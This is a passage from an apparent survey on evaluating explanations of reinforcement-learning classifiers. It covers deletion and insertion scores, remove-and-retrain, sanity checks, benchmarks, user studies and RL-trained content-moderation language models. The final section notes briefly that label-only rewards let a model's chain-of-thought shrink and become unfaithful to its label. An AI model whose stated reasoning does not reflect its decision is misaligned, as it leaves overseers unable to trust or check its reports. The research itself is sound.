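| 1, 2, ignored | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1, ignored, 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ignored, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

When the alarm needs both features, insertion distinguishes the correct ranking from one that puts the ignored feature second, but deletion does not, because the output has already dropped after one removal. When either feature is enough, only deletion distinguishes the two rankings. Raw deletion scores are also hard to interpret without a reference, since the correct ranking scores 0.23 on the first detector and 0.50 on the second. A random ranking averages 0.32 and 0.68, respectively.

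*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts close to the real input, while insertion starts from an arbitrary input far from it. Maps that spread importance widely do better on insertion because they add secondary evidence early. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists other choices that affect the result: how large a piece to remove, what to replace it with, and whether to track the model's output for the predicted class or the true one. The predicted class is the right one for explaining a decision, especially a wrong decision.

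### Scores that resemble the method they test

Infidelity treats attributions as predictions. If $I$ is a change subtracted from the input $x$ and $\phi$ is the list of attributions, Sarpong and Commey give the score as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual change in output, so lower is better. The score depends on the changes tested. When both features of the small detector are on, switching them off one at a time gives each an attribution of 0.8. KernelSHAP gives each 0.4 if both are off in its background record.

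| Change tested | Actual drop | Squared error, one-at-a-time | Squared error, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature switched off | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both features switched off | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |

Each method gets a perfect score on the change that matches its own definition.

The same thing happens on real data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using supervised linear and tree-based models. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean. It often scored 0.98 or more on a faithfulness score that runs from −1 to 1, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to the score and the method using similar perturbations. On selectivity, a form of deletion, the three methods scored almost the same.

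Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order to two other common scores: comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those features. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately represents the model" leaves several choices open, and that these must be justified by how the explanation will be used. For example, an analyst needs comprehensiveness to learn what would cancel an alarm and sufficiency to learn what was enough to cause it.

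It also helps to check whether a higher score means a more faithful explanation. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as 1 minus the relative change in output after masking the top features, but interprets a value near 1 as a noticeable change. Under this formula, a value near 1 means little change. If masking lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.11, and if masking does nothing, it is 1. The paper correctly warns that such scores become uninformative when a model is extremely confident, as a policy trained with PPO often is.

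### Remove and retrain

When the output falls after a deletion, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to a strange input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to distinguish these two causes. They replace the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy, taking a larger fall to mean a better ranking.

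Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images still reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these. Under ROAR, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, were much better.

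ROAR, however, tests a retrained model, not the one that made the decision. Suppose a detector uses only one of two features that always match. A faithful explanation identifies the feature the detector uses, but a retrained detector can switch to the other without losing accuracy, so the explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore remove different fractions of the input, since accuracy should drop once all copies of a feature are gone.

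Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in ROAR. Blurring an attribution map without consulting the model cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such biases. The shape of the removed area seems to be the cause. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random and 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring columns in a table have no spatial meaning, so this bias should matter less for tabular classifiers.

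Training time is a bigger obstacle for RL classifiers, which are already slow to train. Testing one explanation method at five levels of removal, with five runs each, means training the classifier 25 times.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs no masking. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and recomputes the saliency map. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. A second test compares the original map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

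Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. Guided backpropagation failed them in the original tests, although it was among the best methods in the Connect Four tournament. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes also depends on the task. When images contained several objects and the label depended on only one, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

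For a classifier trained with PPO, a useful control is to randomise only the critic's final layer, which should leave an explanation of the label unchanged. If the explanation changes, it was probably computed for the wrong output.

### Stability

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions within a chosen distance of the input. A low value is convenient for users but does not show that the explanation is faithful, because a method that gives every record the same attributions would score zero.

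Pereira and colleagues found LIME the most stable of their three methods, although it did worst on their main faithfulness score. KernelSHAP looked unstable, but they ran it with only 200 samples on datasets that averaged 93 features. The SHAP library's default for that many features is over 2,200, so much of the instability may have been sampling noise. Running KernelSHAP twice on the same record would show how much the explanations vary from sampling alone.

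If a classifier responds differently to nearby inputs, a faithful explanation has to differ between them too. Zou and colleagues measured gradients that were sensitive to noise, so an unstable explanation of an RL classifier could be accurate.

### Agreement between methods

Practitioners often run several explanation methods and get different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines six measures of this disagreement, based on practitioners' own descriptions of it. Four compare the top $k$ features. Suppose two methods explain the same alarm as follows, with a plus sign for features that raised the output.

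| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port (+) | Port (−) |
| 2 | Packet size (+) | Duration (−) |
| 3 | Duration (−) | Packet size (+) |

Feature agreement is 1, because both lists contain the same three features. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only the port has the same position in both. Sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement is 0, because no feature has the same position and sign in both lists. The remaining two measures compare rankings over a larger set of features, one by correlation and the other by checking the order of each pair of features.

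None of the six scores is calculated using the model itself. Two methods can agree because they share a mistake, such as using the same unsuitable background data, or disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods treat absent features, baselines and perturbations the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training objective, so a high score may also be a result of the developer training for it.

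### The Atari benchmark

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André describe their work as the first to compare the fidelity of different saliency maps for deep RL agents computationally. They trained one DQN agent for each of Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They tested five methods: the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME, RISE (which averages over random masks), and occlusion (which covers one small square at a time).

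The sanity checks randomised the networks layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps in 1,000 states per game. Most methods passed. The blurring method's maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles didn't help, but measuring only the chosen action's output did. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that the method includes changes to irrelevant actions. LIME's maps stayed similar by one measure, probably because LIME divides a frame into the same patches whatever the weights are.

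For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues revealed 84 pixels at a time, again in 1,000 states per game. The hidden pixels were black or random noise. They tracked the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its original value, and that action's advantage over the other actions. The table shows the average areas under these curves for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better.

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
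|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurring | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, Quickshift patches | 2.49 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.44 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

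Changing the colour of the squares moved occlusion from first place to below a random map. With black pixels, SARFA had the best advantage score in three of the four games, and LIME had the best in Breakout. With noise, random maps had better advantage scores than all the original methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

The spread between states was often as large as the average. Huber and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the insertion score, so the table shows what each method can score after tuning. Their appendix gives SARFA's formula with $D_{KL}$ in place of $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$. If the code does the same, they tested a somewhat different method.

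The effect of the replacement value should apply equally to classifiers. The difference between Q-value and advantage matters mainly for DQN classifiers trained in long episodes.

### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the setting of a tabular classifier. Four of its six environments present the agent with a list of features. These are a commercial basketball game (520 features and 52 actions), Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Flappy Bird. The other two, Breakout and Pong, use images. The scores treat each recorded state separately, like a record in classification.

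Two of the five measures set features to zero and count how often the agent still chooses the same action. The action should change often when important features are set to zero and rarely when unimportant ones are. Two more measures add a little random noise to important or unimportant features and measure the change in the network's output. The fifth, Relative Input Stability, divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input and takes the largest value among nearby inputs. The table shows the best of seven explainers on each measure.

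| Measure | Basketball | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action, important features masked (lower is better) | TabularSHAP 0.214 | TabularSHAP 0.116 | TabularSHAP 0.134 | TabularSHAP 0.331 |
| Same action, unimportant features masked (higher is better) | TabularSHAP 0.894 | TabularSHAP 0.693 | TabularSHAP 0.960 | SARFA 0.573 |
| Output change, noise on important features (higher is better) | LIME 0.954 | LIME 6.179 | GradientSHAP 0.655 | Integrated Gradients 3.104 |
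| Output change, noise on unimportant features (lower is better) | LIME 0.274 | LIME 3.755 | Integrated Gradients 0.311 | TabularSHAP 1.685 |
| Relative Input Stability (lower is better) | TabularSHAP 1.023 | DeepSHAP 2.623 | Integrated Gradients 13.713 | DeepSHAP 7.355 |

TabularSHAP, the benchmark team's own method, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent's actions and computes Shapley values for the trees. It scored best in seven of the eight masking comparisons. But in Cart Pole, adding noise to the features it rated important changed the network's output less (0.452) than adding noise to those it rated unimportant (0.522). A likely reason is that the trees learn only which action the agent chose, not how its Q-values vary. On images, which TabularSHAP does not cover, DeepSHAP was best at finding the features whose masking changed the action.

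Two details of the scoring also affect the results. Xiong and colleagues ranked features by both signed and absolute importance and kept the better result, which can only help methods that produce negative values. They also masked features with zero, which is a real value in Cart Pole, where a zero angle means the pole is upright.

The team's practical example is easier to interpret. A fighting-game agent kept repeating an attack instead of following it with a special move. TabularSHAP pointed to the feature that records whether the move is available, and developers found a bug that wrongly set it to "unavailable". After they fixed it, the agent learned the combination.

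### Benchmarks since then

Later work uses more scores side by side, but researchers have not agreed on a single one. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) evaluates explanations of game-playing agents on faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Its own method, VisionMask, had the best faithfulness scores except for deletion in one game, where RISE scored slightly better. For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* found no attribution method that was best in every setting.

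*ReShap* (2026) still uses "fidelity" to mean a surrogate's agreement with the original policy, so its figures can't be compared with deletion or infidelity scores. None of these benchmarks includes a one-step RL classifier.

### Can a method exploit the masking?

Any score computed by hiding features can involve off-manifold inputs, and an explanation can then score well by naming features whose removal makes the model's output erratic. Suppose an intrusion detector treats UDP and TCP alike but gives erratic outputs for connections with no protocol. An explanation that ranks the UDP column first will get an excellent deletion score, because switching that column off leaves the connection with no protocol.

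*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes a photograph in which masking only the background cut the classifier's probability to 0.003, although the car was still fully visible. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

One option is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, as the 2019 paper does. This keeps the input realistic, but the score also depends on the generator. For tabular data, one can draw the hidden values from real records that match the visible values, if enough such records exist.

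Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that this made such inputs much less out-of-distribution, whatever the replacement value. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model before scoring explanations, but the copy may not use the same features as the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by using the tuned model in place of the original, and reports no loss of performance on 16 text datasets.

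Training on masked inputs has its own risk, which *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) calls encoding the prediction in the explanation. An explainer trained together with the classifier could always reveal column 1 for attacks and column 2 for harmless traffic. The classifier could then infer the label from which column is visible and ignore the value in it. Choosing the masks at random during training prevents this.

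### Action probability or reward

The removal test in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures lost performance, so its ranking can differ from that of a score based on action probabilities. As before, if the true chance of an attack is $p$, a one-step policy that answers "attack" with probability $\pi$ has an expected reward of $(2\pi - 1)(2p - 1)$. The table shows the effect of hiding the most important feature in each of three records.

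| True chance of attack | $\pi$ before and after hiding | Fall in action probability | Fall in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.8 | −1.28 |

The first feature completely determines the label, but a reward-based score gives it no importance because both labels receive the same average reward. On the third record, the model relies on a misleading feature, and hiding that feature raises the reward. A reward-based score would therefore penalise an explanation for identifying the kind of fault a developer is looking for. Action probabilities, or the label itself, are a better basis for judging faithfulness, since reward-based scores instead measure which features help the classifier do its job.

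### Scores for a one-step classifier on tabular data

Deletion and insertion suit this kind of classifier if related columns, such as those for the protocol, are hidden together and replaced with values from real records. It is best to run both and track the difference between two logits or Q-values and whether the label changes. Ten features have only 1,024 combinations to hide, so one can test them all instead of following a single ranking.

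Weight randomisation takes little computation and can show that a method is broken or that the wrong output was chosen. ROAR is better suited to finding which features carry information for the task. Scores that measure whether a map falls within a region of an image are not useful here. A short explanation is easier to read but not more faithful.

A minimal report of faithfulness should contain:

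- the output explained, the method, its background data and its number of samples;
- what replaces a hidden feature, and how many of the resulting records are impossible;
- deletion and insertion scores for each label separately, next to those of a random ranking and of a simple ranking that ignores the model, such as each feature's correlation with the label;
- the variation between repeated runs on the same record, and between classifiers trained from different random starting points;
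- the results of weight randomisation and of at least one planted-feature test;
- the decision that the explanation is meant to support, and why the chosen scores fit it.

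## Studies with human users

Deletion scores and sanity checks don't involve people, so they can't show whether an analyst reads an explanation correctly or makes better decisions with it. Researchers have tested this with game-playing agents, a treatment policy for intensive care and mock security alerts, but not with a one-step RL classifier.

### Strategy summaries and saliency maps

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) ran what they believe was the first user study to combine global and local explanations of RL agents. They trained three DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent earned the normal game score. Another earned rewards only for power pills, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while. The third lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it.

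The 133 participants, recruited online, watched five short clips of each agent. Half of the participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS based on the gap between the two highest Q-values, and the other half saw randomly chosen clips. Half of each group also saw a green saliency map, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, laid over the video.

In one task, participants chose which of two agents should play for them, and earned a bonus if they picked the one with the higher average score. In the other, they described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that were most important to that strategy.

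| Clips | Saliency map | Better agent chosen | Score for selecting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips mattered most. Without saliency maps, choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved both results. With maps, it significantly improved only the selection of objects. Adding maps did not significantly improve either result, and adding them to random clips halved the object score. Maps seemed to help people describe strategies in words when the clips came from HIGHLIGHTS (2.13 points against 1.50), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

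Most participants in the map groups never mentioned the green highlighting when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the highlighting was hard to follow in a moving video. Some people also misread it. In pilot studies, an agent that had not yet learned what was important had saliency spread over the screen, and a few participants thought it was good because they took the spread to mean that it considered more information.

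The scoring may also have put the maps at a disadvantage. Nobody knows the true reasons for an agent's moves, so the researchers derived the correct answers from the rewards. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for selecting Pac-Man or power pills and lost one for selecting any other object. But the maps suggested that the networks responded mainly to the area around Pac-Man rather than directly to their goals, so a map could show this correctly and still not help anyone guess the reward.

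### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition splits the reward into named components, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, and trains the network to estimate a separate Q-value for each. The agent takes the action whose Q-values have the largest sum, so a bar chart of those Q-values shows which components favoured that action.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested these charts in place of saliency maps. They again compared HIGHLIGHTS with random moments, each with and without the local explanation. After screening, 127 people judged agents that drove on a simulated highway, and 159 judged agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent valued more, or that it valued both equally.

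The bar charts significantly improved the answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only without bar charts. Combining the two was no better overall than showing bar charts with random moments. The combination may have helped when an agent's rewards were similar in size, as with a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both explanations were right about this agent 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bar charts with random moments, but the confidence intervals overlap.

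The task suited the bar charts well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because its questions were about the quantities that the charts display. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers even used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct. The groups with bar charts also saw still images while the others saw videos, so the format may account for part of the difference.

Reward decomposition could be useful for an RL classifier with unequal rewards. Anwer and colleagues' attack detector for vehicles receives +1 for a correct label, −5 for a missed attack and −1 for a false alarm. If a connection has a 30% chance of being an attack, and later records are ignored, the expected reward is −0.4 for labeling it an attack and −0.8 for labeling it normal.

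| Label | Correct label | Missed attack | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | +0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| "Harmless" | +0.7 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.8 |

The detector should raise an alarm even though the connection is probably harmless, and the −1.5 shows why. But the decomposition doesn't show which features led to the 30% estimate, so an analyst would need feature attributions as well. The classifier also has to be trained with separate components from the start, so the explanation is intrinsic rather than post-hoc.

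### xSRL: a policy graph with estimates of risk

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent's actions locally with separate estimates of reward and risk. After the agent is trained, the method keeps its policy fixed and trains two additional critics. One estimates the future reward of an action, and the other estimates the future penalty for safety violations, such as hitting a wall.

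xSRL's global explanation is an abstract policy graph like Topin and Veloso's, with each node described in English and the agent's actions marked on the arrows. xSRL adds the average reward and risk estimates to every node. If a separate safety policy can override the agent, each arrow also shows which of the two policies made most of the decisions there.

The graphs were not very faithful. In a navigation task, the graph's predicted action matched the agent's 63.4% of the time. When an adversary forced the agent to take harmful actions at an attack rate of 50%, the match rate fell to 42.8%. For three agents with added safety mechanisms, it was between 31.7% and 34.3%. The normalised error of the risk estimates ranged from 33.2% to 62.8% across the five agents. The paper's introduction describes this error as below 33.5%, but that is true of only one agent.

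Shefin and colleagues then divided 270 people equally among nine conditions, one for each pairing of three kinds of explanation with the three safety mechanisms. Participants predicted what the agent would do in a risky state, why it would do so, and whether it would reach its goal safely. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Agent under attack, no protection | Agent under attack, with protection |
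|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph clearly helped with the unprotected agents, but adding the risk estimates to it made no difference for them. For the protected agents, xSRL produced 10 more correct answers out of 270 than the graph alone, which could easily be due to chance. The claim that combining the graph with risk estimates works best therefore has little support. One of the paper's more detailed tables understates the graph's performance. It lists 40.2% for one protected agent, but the reported average implies about 68%.

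Participants also watched videos of the agent failing without protection and succeeding with it. No group saw only the videos, so participants may have got some answers right because of the videos rather than the explanations. This would also explain why they did fairly well with a graph that correctly predicted only a third of the protected agents' actions.

### Satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding

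Participants in these experiments also rated their confidence or satisfaction, and the ratings often did not match their performance. In the highway experiment by Septon and colleagues, the bar charts improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a new kind of summary of cooperating agents. The summary helped 20 participants answer questions about coordination, but they showed only a limited preference for it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), however, explanations raised both satisfaction and the share of people who correctly identified why an agent had run into trouble. In one scenario, that share rose from 33% to 86%.

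*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) directly tested whether people can be satisfied with an empty explanation. The study asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to claim their state pension. During practice, one group got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group got placebo explanations, which only restated that the recommended age would pay the most. A third group got no explanations.

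When tested without help, people who had received useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Only the difference in error from the placebo group was statistically significant, but useful explanations also led to significantly higher bonuses than no explanations. Yet the two groups with explanations differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale in their satisfaction with the AI agent. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people rated their understanding of a model lower after taking a test on it.

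Such ratings can't be evidence of faithfulness either, because the raters don't know what the network relies on. An analyst shown the same explanation for two detectors that use different features would have no reason to rate it differently.

Many evaluations of SHAP rely on users' ratings. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that nurses who viewed SHAP explanations more often were more satisfied with the scheduling system (a correlation of 0.456). The paper acknowledges that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations. The study also did not test whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

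### Doctors who received advice from an RL policy

The experiment that comes closest to studying an RL classifier in professional use involved the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients to recommend doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. It assigns each patient to one of 750 groups of similar cases and recommends doses for that group. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients described on a screen. For each case, the doctors saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with the five features most important to it.

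Seeing the AI's recommendation changed the fluid dose doctors chose by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with seeing only the data. When the recommendation came with an explanation, the change was 85 ml per hour. The change in the other drug's dose was the same with and without an explanation. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations.

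The feature scores may not have been faithful. They ranked features by how close the patient's values were to the average of the assigned group, so a feature with much the same average in every group may rank first even though it played no part in the assignment. Some doctors commented that the listed features made little physiological sense. The scores could have been describing an unusual policy faithfully or measuring importance poorly, and the doctors could not tell which.

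One hope is that explanations help people reject bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* with 19 doctors in a simulated hospital room. The doctors saw safe or unsafe recommendations from a fictional AI, with four kinds of explanation modelled on those of real RL systems: similar training cases, differences in Q-values, predicted mortality and feature importance.

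Doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 eye fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the experiment was too small to confirm this difference. How useful doctors found an explanation again did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

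Doctors can also correct poor advice without an explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians advice from an AI system that did well overall but poorly in complex cases. In six complex cases, always following its recommendations would have produced the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw these recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who got less prescriptive advice. The researchers think that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. This effect depends on how physicians react, so a score calculated from the model and its explanations could not have predicted it.

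### Security analysts

There is less evidence about security analysts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to classify alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each participant classified four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported trust (0–100) |
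|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 |

Less experienced participants tended to accept the written reasons uncritically. The trust ratings measure how much people trust the system. Rajhans, who works for a security company, calls this "trust calibration", but measuring calibration would require comparing that trust with how often the system is right. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, and its recommendations came from a fixed template built with a language model, not from a trained detector. It is therefore about how to present explanations, and its results don't apply directly to SHAP values.

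Most research on real detectors has not included such a test. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, analysts helped identify the features that matter for classifying alerts. An explanation's agreement with their list measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. *PROVEX* (2025) presents an explainable detector intended to increase analysts' trust, but leaves a study with analysts to future work. *ContextBuddy* (2025) has people classify intrusion alerts with SHAP values on the screen, but it compares unaided work with two versions of a complete assistant, so it can't isolate the effect of SHAP.

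*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists practical obstacles that faithfulness scores also don't measure. Explanations often don't fit into analysts' existing tools, don't match the concepts analysts use in an investigation, or slow the investigation down.

### Testing whether people understand a classifier

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. Participants might predict an agent's next action, identify its goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. For a one-step classifier, the next action is the label. Asking about the goal can still be useful when rewards are unequal, since an analyst should know whether a detector was trained mainly to avoid missed attacks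 or to avoid false alarms.

However, predicting the label is a weak test of SHAP values. Because of the efficiency axiom, someone who knows the average output can add the values to it and work out the label without reading the feature names. Shuffling the values among the features would not change the total, so people could predict the label just as well from an explanation that was wrong about every feature.

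A better study would ask participants what the detector would do if a particular feature changed, then run the detector to check their answers. One group would see the real explanation, another a shuffled one, and a third none. If the real explanation helps no more than the shuffled one, participants are not learning anything from how the scores are matched to features. As with surrogate models, researchers should score the answers separately for each label.

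A poor result could still mean that the explanation is unfaithful, that people misread it, or that it lacks the information needed to answer the question, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved can happen with SHAP. Training the detector to rely on a planted marker helps separate these causes. If tests confirm that the detector uses the marker and the explanation ranks the marker first, but people still fail to predict what happens when it is removed, the problem is how they read the explanation.

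### From game agents to classifiers of records

The benefit of HIGHLIGHTS carries over only partly, because unrelated records have no sequence of moves to show. The more general result, that people's understanding depends on which decisions they see, probably still applies. An analyst who has seen explanations only for obvious attacks may have a poor idea of how the detector treats borderline connections.

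Saliency maps may be more helpful for image classifiers than the disappointing results suggest, because a brain scan doesn't move and users don't have to work out how a highlighted region fits into a long-term plan. Huber and colleagues cite two experiments in which saliency maps helped people predict the decisions of image classifiers, although participants were right only about 60% of the time. Tables of network features are harder to judge, because a score for "mean packet size" is less easy to interpret than a bright patch on a tumour.

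Most participants in the game experiments were members of the public who learned the task within minutes, whereas analysts have years of experience with attacks. That experience can help them notice a suspicious feature, but it can also lead them to accept a familiar one too quickly. The weak link between ratings and behaviour is more likely to apply to analysts, since it appeared both among online participants judging game agents and among doctors advised by an RL policy.

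## Language models trained with reinforcement learning to classify text

Online platforms and chatbot developers increasingly use large language models to decide whether a text breaks a rule. The model reads a prompt that contains the rule and the text, writes some reasoning, and ends with a label such as "harmful" or "allowed". It is an RL classifier if it was trained with rewards for giving the right label.

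An analyst can explain the model's label by reading its reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, or by computing attributions over the words of the prompt afterwards, as with any other classifier. The model generates the label from both the prompt and the chain of thought.

### How reward turns a language model into a classifier

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. In reinforcement learning, that text is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward comes only at the end of the response. The messages being classified are unrelated to each other, like network connections, but each token in a response can affect every later one.

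Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe such training on three moderation tasks at Meta. Their prompts contain instructions, a policy, the content and account details such as username, country and follower count. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which resembles PPO but has no critic. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and the reward $R_i$ of each becomes an advantage

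$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses have the right label and earn 1, while the other two earn 0, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A correct label therefore earns credit for the whole response, including sentences that contributed nothing to it, so this reward does not require the reasoning to be faithful.

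When the reward depended only on the label, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, often with little content before the verdict. Liu and colleagues therefore combined four equally weighted rewards: for the correct label, the right format, a length within a target range, and reasoning that applies the policy well. A second language model or human annotators judged the reasoning. The table shows F1 on one task for two Qwen models.

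| Rewards | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| All four | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The reduction in labelled data is clearer, since reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised training on tens of thousands. On one task, training on the 61 examples where the model's sampled answers disagreed gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. When every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model has nothing to learn from, which helps explain this result.

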